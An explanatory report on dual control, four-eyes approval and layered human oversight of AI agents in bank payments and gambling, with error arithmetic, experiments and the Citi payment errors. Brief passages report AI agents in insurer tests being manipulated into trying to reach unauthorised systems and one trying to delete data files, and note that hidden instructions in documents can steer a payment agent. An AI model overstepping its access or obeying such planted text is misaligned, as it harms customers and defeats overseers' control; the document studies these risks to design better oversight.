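# Dual control and layered human supervision of AI in high-risk financial transactions and gambling

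## Dual control, layered supervision and what AI changes

Dual control means that no person or system can complete a sensitive action alone. Banks use it for large payments and vault access, and casinos use it for cash and chips. Both usually add further checks, such as automatic limits, a supervisor or an auditor. This is called layered supervision, and each control is meant to catch what the previous one missed. These arrangements developed around human staff. AI systems now prepare payments, score them for fraud and in some cases act without anyone approving each step, so whoever designs the controls has to work out again who or what checks each step.

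The reasoning is clearest with cash, because banknotes carry no owner's name and are hard to trace once stolen. Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, therefore check whether opening and closing a vault requires dual control and whether staff do surprise counts of all the currency (*Other Assets and Liabilities*, 2018). Casinos also keep their money in a form that is easy to move, and they have similar two-person rules. Electronic money is even easier to move because nobody has to carry it.

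### A wire transfer from request to reconciliation

A wire transfer is an electronic payment from one bank to another, typically large and urgent. Suppose a manufacturer owes a new supplier $250,000. A clerk in its finance department enters the supplier's name, its account number and the amount on the bank's website. The clerk is the maker, the party that prepares an action. The payment stays pending until the finance manager compares it with the invoice and approves or rejects it. She is the checker, the separate party that verifies the action and releases it. Bankers also call this arrangement the four-eyes principle.

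Dual approval is the form of dual control in which two authorised people must each approve an action before it takes effect. In *To stop scammers, banks should offer dual approval of transactions*, an opinion article for bankers, Roberts uses the term for the maker-and-checker routine that business customers already have, so he counts the maker's entry as one of the two approvals. That is reasonable when the maker is a person who has read the invoice, but doubtful when the maker is a program.

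The bank then follows a similar routine. An employee confirms that the instruction came from the customer, often through a callback (a phone call to the customer, preferably on a number already on file). One employee enters the payment order in the bank's wire system and a colleague approves it. Examiners following the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025) look for different people to set up access rights, originate payments and approve them. Dividing the steps of a process so that nobody controls all of them is called segregation of duties. Setting up access is easy to overlook because it moves no money, but an administrator who could also send wires could create an account for a fictitious colleague and use it to approve them. The FDIC therefore also says that administrators should be unable to transact, and that nobody authorised to send wires should hold more than one set of credentials.

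A bank can also use software to cap the amount each employee may enter or approve, restrict the hours for entering instructions, exclude certain countries and require extra steps for a new beneficiary, such as this supplier. If the payment passes these checks, it goes out over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for payments between banks. Settlement is "immediate, final, and irrevocable", and a single payment can be as large as $999,999,999.99.

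Afterwards another employee reconciles the account by comparing the money that left with the money that should have left. The FDIC wants this done from independent data, meaning records that the wire system did not generate. A thief or a faulty program that altered the payment may have altered that system's records too.

Not every institution has enough staff for all these controls. The NCUA, which regulates US credit unions, expects larger ones to have different employees initiate, approve and reconcile wires, but accepts that a small one may ask a board member to approve them (*Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, 2017). The FDIC mentions dual approval as a compensating control for banks with too few staff to segregate duties fully. Dual approval and segregation of duties overlap but are not the same, since two employees with identical powers can approve each other's payments even though neither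 has a separate duty.

Beyond the staff who work in or near payments, banks organise control across the whole firm in three lines of defence: the business unit, an independent risk and compliance function, and internal audit. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* describes the third line as "an independent review", and the Central Bank of Bahrain (2020) explicitly names internal audit. Current Basel guidelines, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), apply the model to all operational risk, including information technology risk, which would presumably cover an AI payment tool.

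Maker and checker both belong to the business unit, so even a perfect four-eyes routine is only one line of defence. The risk function reads reports on wire volumes, values and exceptions, and auditors test whether the controls operated as written. Neither would normally review the $250,000 payment while it is pending. But they can find patterns, such as a manager who approves every payment within seconds or a limit that someone raised for one urgent deal and never lowered.

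### Error, insider fraud and stolen access

These controls address three threats, and they work differently against each.

The simplest problem dual control addresses is honest error, such as a clerk typing an extra zero or copying the account number from an old invoice. According to the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a second participant "causes the work of one to serve as proof for the accuracy of another". This only holds if the checker compares the clerk's form with the current invoice. A manager who reads only the form will catch an absurd amount but miss a wrong account number that looks plausible.

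Dual control reduces a single insider's opportunity for fraud. A clerk who invents a supplier has to deceive the manager or recruit her, and the same manual states that the possibility of fraud "diminishes considerably" when two or more people must take part. A later edition of the FDIC manual lists joint custody, vacation policies and rotation of personnel alongside segregation of duties. Vacations and rotation help because many frauds need constant attention, and a stand-in may notice what the regular employee has been hiding. Two colluding insiders can still defeat a two-person rule, which is one reason to have auditors as well.

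Dual control also helps against outsiders using stolen access, because, as Roberts notes, two sets of credentials are harder to steal than one. Roberts also discusses scams in which the criminal steals no password but persuades the account holder to send the money. A callback is weak here, since the deceived person will sincerely confirm the payment. A second approver who has not spoken to the scammer is more likely to notice the deception. This mechanism is believable, but Roberts gives no loss figures for it.

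Outsiders can also attack dual control. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, describes a hypothetical example in the June 2026 consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In this scenario, which a British industry group added to its library for planning exercises, attackers use AI to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, which they use for theft and unauthorised transactions. An attacker who can create staff accounts can act as both maker and checker, so the transaction will appear to have met the two-person rule.

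### Where AI can stand in the sequence

AI can take over the maker's place, the checker's place, or the whole action. The human's job changes each time.

An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions through software tools, could take over the maker's role. In the manufacturer's finance department, it could read the supplier's invoice, match it to a purchase order and fill in the wire, which the manager would still release. She would then be checking a machine's work, probably much more of it than a clerk could produce, and would be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. She would also lose a colleague who might have remembered that the supplier changed banks last week. The Financial Stability Board suggests documenting the data and tools an agent used and its reasoning at each decision point, which would at least give her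 something to question. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists workforce deskilling among the risks in the Board's final report. This problem develops more slowly, as managers who have never prepared a payment themselves have less experience to draw on when checking one.

When an AI agent is the maker and a person is the checker, the process still satisfies dual control because neither can complete the payment alone, but it doesn't satisfy dual approval because only one person has approved the payment. A firm that replaces its clerk with an agent goes from two human judgements to one, though its workflow diagram may look the same.

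When AI is the checker or screener, a person prepares the payment and a model scores or approves it. According to the Board's draft, banks already use older kinds of AI for fraud detection and internal controls but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. People investigate the alerts but never see the payments the model passes, so somebody also has to sample those payments. Otherwise, the firm will learn about misses only from its losses. Somebody also has to confirm that the model receives every payment. The FDIC suggests that its examiners ask whether the fraud software covers all wires.

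A model used alongside a human checker adds a layer of control, provided the checker does not become less careful because of it. If the model replaces the checker, the clerk becomes the only human involved in the payment, and a dishonest clerk only has to learn which payments the model approves.

When AI is the executor, it trades, pays invoices below some threshold or blocks an account without approval. People then do most of their work beforehand, by deciding what the system may access or change, and the rest afterwards, by monitoring it, stopping it and repairing any damage. The Board's final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that highly autonomous systems may act "unpredictably or outside intended boundaries". DIGIT describes one of the report's case studies, in which people could manipulate agents into trying to access unauthorised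 systems during a large life insurer's tests, and one agent tried to delete data files. The tests show what agents may attempt, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

An agent with payment credentials combines all three threats. It can misread an invoice. It can exceed its authority as a dishonest employee would, but without a motive that anyone could notice or deter. An outsider who hides instructions in a document may be able to steer it without stealing a password. Controls that rely on fear of dismissal do not work on an agent, but separate access rights and spending caps work much as before. The Board seems to have moved towards this view. In its June draft, it spoke of treating agents as "synthetic employees"; CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board dropped the phrase from the final text and warned that agents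 "do not reason like humans".

### Forms of human oversight

The Financial Stability Board listed six common forms of human oversight in its June draft. The final report, a set of twelve voluntary practices, followed on 15 October 2026. The examples in the right-hand column below apply the draft's list to the manufacturer and its bank.

| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves every decision the AI makes | The manager releases each wire the agent prepares |
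| AI in the loop | AI supports the people doing the oversight | A model raises an alert and an employee decides what to do |
| Human on the loop | A person intervenes periodically or only where necessary | The agent pays routine invoices and an employee takes over doubtful ones |
| Human in command | People set the AI's degree of autonomy and its guardrails | Directors allow the agent to pay existing suppliers only |
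| Kill switch | People can halt the AI or constrain it, fully or by degrees | An operator suspends the agent and holds its queued payments |
| Contestability | People can appeal against an AI output and seek redress | A customer challenges a block on an account |

A firm can use several of these at once. The two that matter most for payments are human in the loop, where a person must approve each action before it happens, and human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, a payment waits with a human in the loop but goes through with a human on the loop.

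A kill switch lets a person immediately stop a system or cancel its pending actions, but it cannot recall a settled Fedwire payment. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on controlling the most advanced AI, that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. They distinguish technical control, whether anyone can stop the system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A night-shift analyst who can reach the switch but must wake a director for permission to use it has only technical control. They also consider a stop that nobody has ever used or tested to be only "a claim".

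The Board's list omits hard limits, which are rules enforced by software outside the AI system that block an action regardless of what the AI or the user tries to do. The nearest item in the draft is the advice to place boundaries on agents, such as prohibited actions, but not every boundary is a hard limit. If a firm writes "never pay more than $50,000" into an agent's instructions, the rule holds only as long as the agent follows its instructions. The same cap set in the wire system is a hard limit because it holds even when the agent malfunctions or someone has hijacked it.

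Such limits are crude. A cap of $50,000 per payment does not stop five payments of $50,000, so the NCUA has examiners confirm that software limits cover the institution's overall account as well as each user. Caps also block some legitimate payments. Their main advantage is that people set them in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading at a preset level so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

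### What makes an action high-risk

Payments usually get a second check because they are large or irreversible, and wires are often both. EPCOR, a payments association, describes wires as few in number, high in value and in most cases irrevocable. The State of Michigan's *Wire Transfers* (2018), a policy for bank examiners, calls them "inherently high risk". It also matters whether the payee is familiar. Roberts would let a mortgage payment through on one approval but pause a $100,000 wire to a new payee.

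Some actions are dangerous even though they move no money. Changing a supplier's bank details is a clerical update, but it redirects every later payment meant for that supplier, and each one will look routine to the person approving it.

The speed at which a fault spreads matters more with AI. A clerk who misunderstands an invoice format makes a handful of mistakes before somebody complains, but an AI agent can repeat the same mistake on every invoice in the queue. Two thousand wrong payments of $500 total $1 million, though none would reach a sensible approval threshold. Trading systems can repeat a fault many times in less time than a person needs to read an alert.

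Of the reasons for human supervision, harm to customers is the least likely to show up in a firm's own loss figures. A mistaken account block may cost the bank nothing and leave a family unable to pay its rent. A gambling operator may even earn more, at least for a while, when its system fails to flag a customer in trouble. An appeal can restore the blocked account, but it is much less use to the gambler, because he has no decision to appeal and may not know that the system assessed him.

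## Why a second check reduces losses, and when it fails to

A second check reduces losses because a faulty payment has to get past two people instead of one. How much it helps depends on how carefully each person checks and whether they miss the same faults. A short formula accounts for both effects, and experiments and bank failures provide rough estimates of its inputs.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

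Suppose two managers each review a payment after a clerk has entered it, and either of them can stop it. Let m1 be the share of faulty payments that one manager misses and m2 the share that her colleague misses. The miss rate is whatever the catch rate leaves over, so a manager who catches 90% of faulty payments misses 10%. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one manager makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, then

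both miss = m1 × m2

If two managers each miss 10% of faulty payments, 1% get past both. Out of 1,000 faulty payments, one manager would let 100 through and the pair would let 10 through. If each payment that got through cost the firm $20,000, adding the second manager would cut the loss from $2 million to $200,000.

This result depends heavily on independence. The correlation r measures how far the managers' misses go together. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both managers miss exactly the same payments. With correlation, the formula becomes

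both miss = m1 × m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

The extra term can be derived by scoring each manager 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Her average score is her miss rate m, and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). The product of the two managers' scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the share of faults that both miss. By the definition of correlation, this average equals m1 × m2 plus r times the product of the two standard deviations.

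If each manager misses 10% of faulty payments, each standard deviation is 0.3. With a correlation r of 0.5, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 4.5%, so the pair misses 5.5% of faulty payments instead of the 1% they would miss if their errors were independent. The second manager still catches 90% of all faults, but the firm needs her only for the ones her colleague missed, and she catches 45% of those.

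Misses can be correlated even if the managers never speak, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose nine faults in ten are obvious, such as an extra zero, and each manager misses 4% of them. The tenth is a wrong account number that looks plausible, and each manager misses 64% of those. Each manager's overall miss rate is still 10%, but both managers miss about 4.2% of faults. A third manager of the same ability would lower this to about 2.6%, compared with 0.1% if the misses were independent.

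The managers may also check less carefully because each relies on the other. If each then misses 30%, 9% still get past both, even when their misses are independent. That is hardly better than one careful manager, and it takes two people's time. If their misses also have a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than one careful manager.

| Each manager misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
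| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 0 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary maker and checker. The clerk's mistake takes the place of the first miss, and the value of the manager's check depends on how often the manager overlooks the mistakes this clerk actually makes.

Two checkers also stop more good payments than one. If two managers each wrongly stop 2% of good payments, independently of each other, and either can veto, the pair stops 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or just under 4%. Take 10,000 payments, of which 10 are faulty. Adding the second manager raises the expected number of faults caught from 9 to 9.9, and the number of false stops from about 200 to about 396. The firm holds up more than 200 good payments for every additional fault it finds, which could be worthwhile for $250,000 wires but not for $40 refunds. Correlation between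 the managers' errors reduces the total number of false stops, because they object to some of the same good payments. But people who see hundreds of false stops may start to approve payments without checking them properly, and then they miss more faults as well.

### Checkers who rely on each other

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether it affects people who supervise automation. In two experiments, participants monitored an automated system and cross-checked its work while handling other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Cymek told some of the paired participants that only the team's performance would count, and told the others to expect feedback on their individual performance.

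Participants in the team-only condition cross-checked less and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. The two partners combined did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair combined did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment with the same three conditions, had similar results.

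A 25% drop in detection rate matters most when the checkers are good. Someone who catches 90% of faults alone would catch 67.5% after such a drop. Two people working independently at that lower rate would together miss 10.6%, slightly more than the 10% that one careful person would miss alone. If each person caught only half the faults alone, adding a second checker would still help, even after the same drop.

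These experiments most closely resemble two analysts watching the same automated system at the same time. In payments, checks usually happen one after the other, and a machine may do the first. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied that arrangement with 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw its marks around the defects. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, missing about 15%, while people checking after the robot found 3.3, missing about 34%.

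The two groups did not differ measurably in how long they searched or how much of each picture they looked at. The experimenters could measure this because the pictures were blurred except in a small square that participants moved with the mouse. Both groups also reported working hard and feeling responsible. The students who checked after the robot had apparently looked at the defects without noticing them, and automation bias may have contributed. A bank that judged its checkers by how long they kept the approval screen open would not detect this problem.

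The robot still improved detection. In the last quarter it marked 19 of 24 defects. If the students left those marks in place, robot and student together found about 22, while a student working alone found about 19. Loafing reduced this gain. The evidence for loafing comes from one small experiment and the five defects per person that the robot missed. The robot's inspection was simulated, and the students had no money at stake. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger outside the laboratory, where people do not assume that a researcher is analysing their behaviour.

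A designer can choose whether the second person sees the first person's decision. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, compared the two options in a task that imitated breast cancer screening. Participants searched noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%.

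Two solo inspectors working independently should together have found about 64%, according to the formula, so the pairs did better than predicted. This is probably because each person in a pair found somewhat more than a solo inspector did, though that difference could be due to chance. Using the miss rates of the paired inspectors, the formula predicts about 73%, very close to the actual result. Pairs also raised 3.0 false alarms per session, compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors, which is close to the doubling expected when either person can raise an alarm.

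In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks from a supposed partner whom Cymek had scripted to be highly reliable. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the marks stopped in the last quarter, they found about as many targets as people working alone, and pairs found 67%, compared with 36% for solo inspectors. Seeing a reliable partner's work therefore made second inspectors put in less effort than first inspectors, but a second check still helped. Cymek also describes two earlier experiments in which participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Second inspectors cut their checking substantially only if they could see a reliable partner's results, and the pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

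A finance manager who approves payments usually sees the clerk's completed entry, has other work waiting and knows that the clerk is nearly always right. Loafing was strongest under these conditions. The bank could hide the account number and amount, have the manager enter them from the invoice and use software to compare the two versions. This would make her check more independent, but it would also mean more typing and more false stops. Another option is to tell each manager which faults she missed, and Cymek's 2018 results directly support this.

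The laboratory results may still be too optimistic for finance. Faulty payments are presumably much rarer than one in ten, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. The participants also did the task for about an hour, not every day for years.

Hospitals have more experience with double checks. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of those doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. Another 92.5% were "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other.

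Among doses that required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, too wide to distinguish a useful benefit from none. Compliance was so high that only 231 doses with a missing or incomplete check were available for comparison, and the 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independent checking works. The double checks took 6.4 minutes each. When nurses voluntarily double-checked a dose, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses who ask for a check voluntarily may care more about the result, but an observational study cannot establish that this was the cause.

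Other hospital research supports this. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, reports that nurses skip the check for reasons including interruptions, high workload, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the check is unnecessary. A systematic review described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking is associated with lower error rates than single-checking, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

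Banks have an advantage over hospitals because a payment can usually wait and the checker can consult separate records. But a conventional approval screen primes the checker by showing the maker's answer from the start, and an approval log will record this primed check in the same way as an independent one.

### Two people who could share the gain

In a fraud, the checker may also notice the fault and deliberately let it through for a share of the money. People usually expect this to become less likely with each person whose agreement the fraudster needs. If one official accepts a corrupt deal with probability p, two officials deciding independently would both accept it with probability p × p.

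Schikora (2011) tested this with a bribery game in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing further, or keep it and return the favour. Returning the favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. Other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders represented the public, so the harm was real, though small.

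In some sessions, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the less corrupt option took effect, so either official could veto the deal. Players stayed with the same partners for ten rounds.

Schikora found that more corrupt deals succeeded with two officials than with one. In the pairs' messages, arguments about profit crowded out concern for others. A lone official who thought only one step ahead would keep the bribe and give nothing back. Pairs seem to have been better at seeing that returning the favour would bring more bribes. They were more reliable partners in corruption, and fraud inside a bank also depends on people keeping their promises to each other.

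Other games have produced different results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the two-person rule to the briber's side. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten writes in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* that the four-eyes principle increased corruption in two experiments and reduced it in one.

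This result doesn't justify dropping the second approver at banks. In Schikora's game the bribe reached both officials at once, so neither had to risk approaching an honest colleague. A clerk who has invented a supplier does have to take that risk, which may deter him. The game also had no auditors and no possibility of dismissal, only a fixed cost for returning the favour. It does suggest that a veto gives little protection when two people can talk privately, gain equally and work together for a long time. That is a reason to have the software choose the approver from a pool and to change the pairs regularly.

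### Two mistakes at Citi

In the Revlon case, Citibank's reviewers had no reason to collude and may have been perfectly diligent. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing the company's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it intended to send them $7.8 million in interest. According to a summary of the appeal decision by the legal research service Midpage (2022), the bank instead sent about $894 million of its own money, the full outstanding principal, because of a data-entry error in its Flexcube software. The principal should have gone to an internal "wash account", which would have kept the money inside the bank.

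Three people handled the payment: one entered it, another checked it and a more senior employee gave final approval. The trial court found in 2021 that all three believed they could keep the principal in the bank by naming the wash account in one field. The software required it in three. Because each reviewer compared the entry with the same wrong idea of a correct one, each person's miss rate for this fault was effectively 100%. Multiplying those rates together still gives 100%, and a fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. A reviewer who had read the software manual might have stopped it, as might a test screen showing how much money would leave the bank.

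Citibank discovered the error the next day and recovered about $385 million. The remainder, roughly $500 million, took more than two years to resolve. The trial court sided with the lenders, but an appeal court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, partly because the lenders had not been entitled to repayment of the principal until 2023 (Mayer Brown, 2022). Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December, according to Law360's running record of the case, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, link the error to the chief executive's removal, large fines and regulatory orders to fix the bank's controls.

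The same banking group made a larger error in April 2024. Sanctions screening had stopped four payments totalling $280 that were intended for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in the system, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not. A second employee, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the bank credited the customer with $81 trillion.

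A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the entry 90 minutes after it was posted. Citigroup reversed it several hours later. No money had left the bank, and Citigroup told reporters that its detective controls would have stopped any from leaving.

The two people who handled the entry worked with the same unfamiliar screen. The third employee caught the error by looking at the balances, where an error of this size was hard to overlook. Because the third check used different evidence, it was less likely to fail along with the first two. Examiners want banks to reconcile wires from independent data for the same reason. But the third check took 90 minutes, which would have been too long for an external wire. A hard limit on the amount could have blocked the entry immediately, since no genuine customer credit comes near $81 trillion.

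In both cases, employees used awkward software for an unusual transaction. A checker who approves ordinary wires every day learns what a normal one looks like, but she has no such experience with a back-up screen. For exceptions, firms may therefore need more than another signature, such as a call to someone who knows the system.

Neither case shows how often second checks fail. A payment that a checker stops at the approval screen rarely becomes news. Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, but banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can reliably compare these figures with other banks'. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many faults the checkers caught.

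### One AI model checking another

A firm may want one AI agent to prepare payments and another model to approve them, because a model can read every invoice without getting bored. Most such agents run on large language models. Even models from different companies learn from similar text, so both may misread the same invoice.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models pick the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They used two public datasets, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. In the first, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the second, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with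 13% at random. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had also found that models' wrong answers were systematically correlated.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to agree when both were wrong. A second copy of the agent's own model is therefore a poor choice of checker. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures. A firm that buys the two best models from competing suppliers will get a less independent check than it might expect. The firm may still let fewer faults through, because better models make fewer mistakes and these figures cover only questions that both models got wrong.

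For the same reason, the 60% is not the r in the miss-rate formula. Suppose the checking model works out the supplier's account number on its own and stops the payment if its answer differs from the agent's. A wrong account number then gets through only if both models make the same mistake. If the agent has misread a set of confusing invoices, and the checker misreads half of them and makes the agent's mistake in 60% of those cases, 30% of the faults get through (0.5 × 0.6). If the checker instead chose at random among three wrong answers whenever it misread an invoice, only about 17% would.

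The checker might instead read the agent's answer and judge whether it is right. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. The overestimate was especially large for models from the same company or family as the grader. The grader also marked down models more accurate than itself, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. In a payment system, a weak checker would therefore approve mistakes it shares with the agent and stop good payments from a better agent.

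Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of models on legal questions, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This overlap is higher than the 2025 figure, but the questions and models were different, so it does not show a trend. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, answering 84.3% of questions correctly compared with 90.5%.

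At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote discards a correct minority answer, but a payment system could instead send every disagreement to a person. A wrong answer would then get through only if all the models agreed on it, which could happen on at most 1.6% of those questions. This rule would cause many false stops, as with two managers who can each veto. A firm could use it for a few large payments, but thousands of small ones would overwhelm the people handling the disagreements.

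Exam questions are an imperfect guide to whether two models will make the same mistake on a payment, because they give every model the same list of plausible wrong answers. An invoice usually has no such list, although an old account number in the supplier's file can mislead two models in much the same way. If both models read the same forged invoice, their agreement is no evidence that it is genuine.

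A more promising approach is to give the checker different evidence or a different method. An agent can take the account number from the invoice while the checker takes it from a supplier record that a person has confirmed by phone. Ordinary software can then compare the two numbers digit by digit, unaffected by plausible wording on the invoice. The firm still has to protect the supplier record, because a wrong number there would defeat the comparison.

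A firm can also measure the overlap between two checkers before relying on them, by giving both the same 200 payments with known faults and counting the misses. Suppose each misses 20, including 11 that both miss. If the checkers were independent, the firm would expect only two joint misses, so r is about 0.5. The second checker has cut the number of undetected faults from 20 to 11, half the reduction that independence would have given. Two hundred faults give only a rough estimate, and the firm would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model.

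## Deciding which AI actions need approval, and by how many people

A firm cannot have two people approve everything an AI agent does. Reviewers who see thousands of harmless payments tend to check less carefully, and the agent loses most of its usefulness if it has to wait for approval before every action. The firm therefore has to decide, for each kind of action, whether the agent may act alone, needs one approval or two, or must be blocked from acting.

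### Sorting actions into tiers

A bank that uses an AI agent to pay bills for small businesses, for example, should start by listing everything the agent can do. It should draw up this list from the agent's access rights and software tools, because a project description only covers what the agent is meant to do. An agent bought to pay invoices may also be able to edit supplier records because the same login covers both. Removing an ability the agent doesn't need takes less work than supervising its use. The list should also include combinations of actions. Adding a payee and paying an existing payee may each look safe, but an agent that can do both can send money anywhere.

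The bank then rates each action on four things. The amount is the most that one fault could cost, including any later payments it would misdirect. Reversibility is how much of that money the bank could get back, and how soon it would have to act. Speed of spread is how many times the agent could repeat the fault before anyone noticed. The effect on customers covers harm to them that doesn't appear in the bank's own losses.

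The worst of these ratings should set the minimum tier. Averaging them would make blocking a customer's account look harmless, because only its effect on the customer is rated serious.

There are five tiers: automatic execution, execution with later review, one approval, two approvals and prohibition. The bank might sort its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Main consideration | Tier |
|---|---|---|
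| Draft a payment without sending it | No money moves | Automatic execution |
| Pay £400 to an established supplier | Small loss, usually recoverable from the next invoice | Execution with later review |
| Pay £40,000 to an established supplier | Larger loss, only partly recoverable | One approval |
| Pay £250,000 to a new supplier | Large loss, hard to recover | Two approvals |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Redirects every later payment | Two approvals |
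| Close a customer's account | Serious harm to the customer | One approval |
| Raise its own payment limit | Removes the other controls | Prohibition |

Reviewing an AI's action afterward prevents a loss only if the bank can still reverse the action. If payments leave in a batch at 5 p.m., a reviewer who checks them at 4 p.m. can stop a bad one, but a reviewer who starts the next morning can only report it. The bank can sometimes make time for review by having the software hold each payment for two hours, so that some payments that would otherwise need approval in advance can be reviewed later instead.

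The two-approval tier needs two people besides the agent, because the agent's own entry is not a human judgement. For prohibited actions, the bank should withdraw the access rights or set a hard limit.

An action and its reversal can need different levels of approval. The agent could hold a suspicious payment immediately, because the money might be gone by the time a person reviewed it, but need approval to release the payment. A gambling operator could let its system stop sending offers to a customer who seems to be in trouble, but require an employee to decide when the offers may resume. An automatic hold should still expire or go to a person for review within a fixed time, so that the customer isn't left waiting indefinitely.

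### When an approval is worth its cost

For payments, the bank can calculate roughly where each tier should begin. Let p be the chance that a payment is faulty, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss that the bank could not recover and k the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the bank pays k and still loses p × (1 − c) × L on average, from the faults that the reviewer misses. The review is worth its cost when the loss it prevents is larger than k:

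p × c × L > k

Dividing both sides by p × c gives the break-even loss, k ÷ (p × c).

Suppose one payment in 2,000 is faulty, a reviewer catches 80% of faults, and each review costs £6, or about nine minutes of an employee's time at £40 an hour. On average, a review then prevents a loss of 0.04% of the amount at risk (0.0005 × 0.8), so it pays for itself when that amount is above £15,000 (£6 ÷ 0.0004).

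A second approval is worth less than the first because the first review has already removed most of the faults. Only one payment in 10,000 is still faulty after that review. If the second reviewer catches half of those faults, her review prevents an expected loss of 0.005% of the amount at risk. Her review therefore saves more than its £6 cost only when that amount is above £120,000 (£6 ÷ 0.00005). This is eight times the threshold for the first approval, although both reviews cost the same.

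The threshold above which a second approval is worth its cost depends heavily on the assumption that the second reviewer catches half of the faults the first one misses. If she caught 80% of them, as she would if the two reviewers' misses were independent, the threshold would be £75,000. If she caught only 10%, it would be £600,000. The threshold also depends on whether the first reviewer stays careful. If he or she relied on the second reviewer and caught 70% of faults instead of 80%, and the second still caught half of the rest, the pair would catch 85%, only five percentage points more than one careful reviewer. The threshold would then double from £120,000 to £240,000.

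These thresholds apply to the unrecoverable loss, which may be much smaller than the payment. If the bank usually recovers 60% of money sent wrongly to established suppliers, a loss of £15,000 corresponds to a payment of £37,500. For a new payee who might be a criminal, the bank should probably assume it will recover nothing, so the first approval should be required for payments starting at £15,000.

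Reviews also have costs beyond the reviewer's time. If she wrongly stops 2% of good payments and each false stop costs £25 to sort out, the average cost of a review rises by about 50p and the first threshold rises to £16,250. Delays can cost more, for instance when a late payment incurs a penalty.

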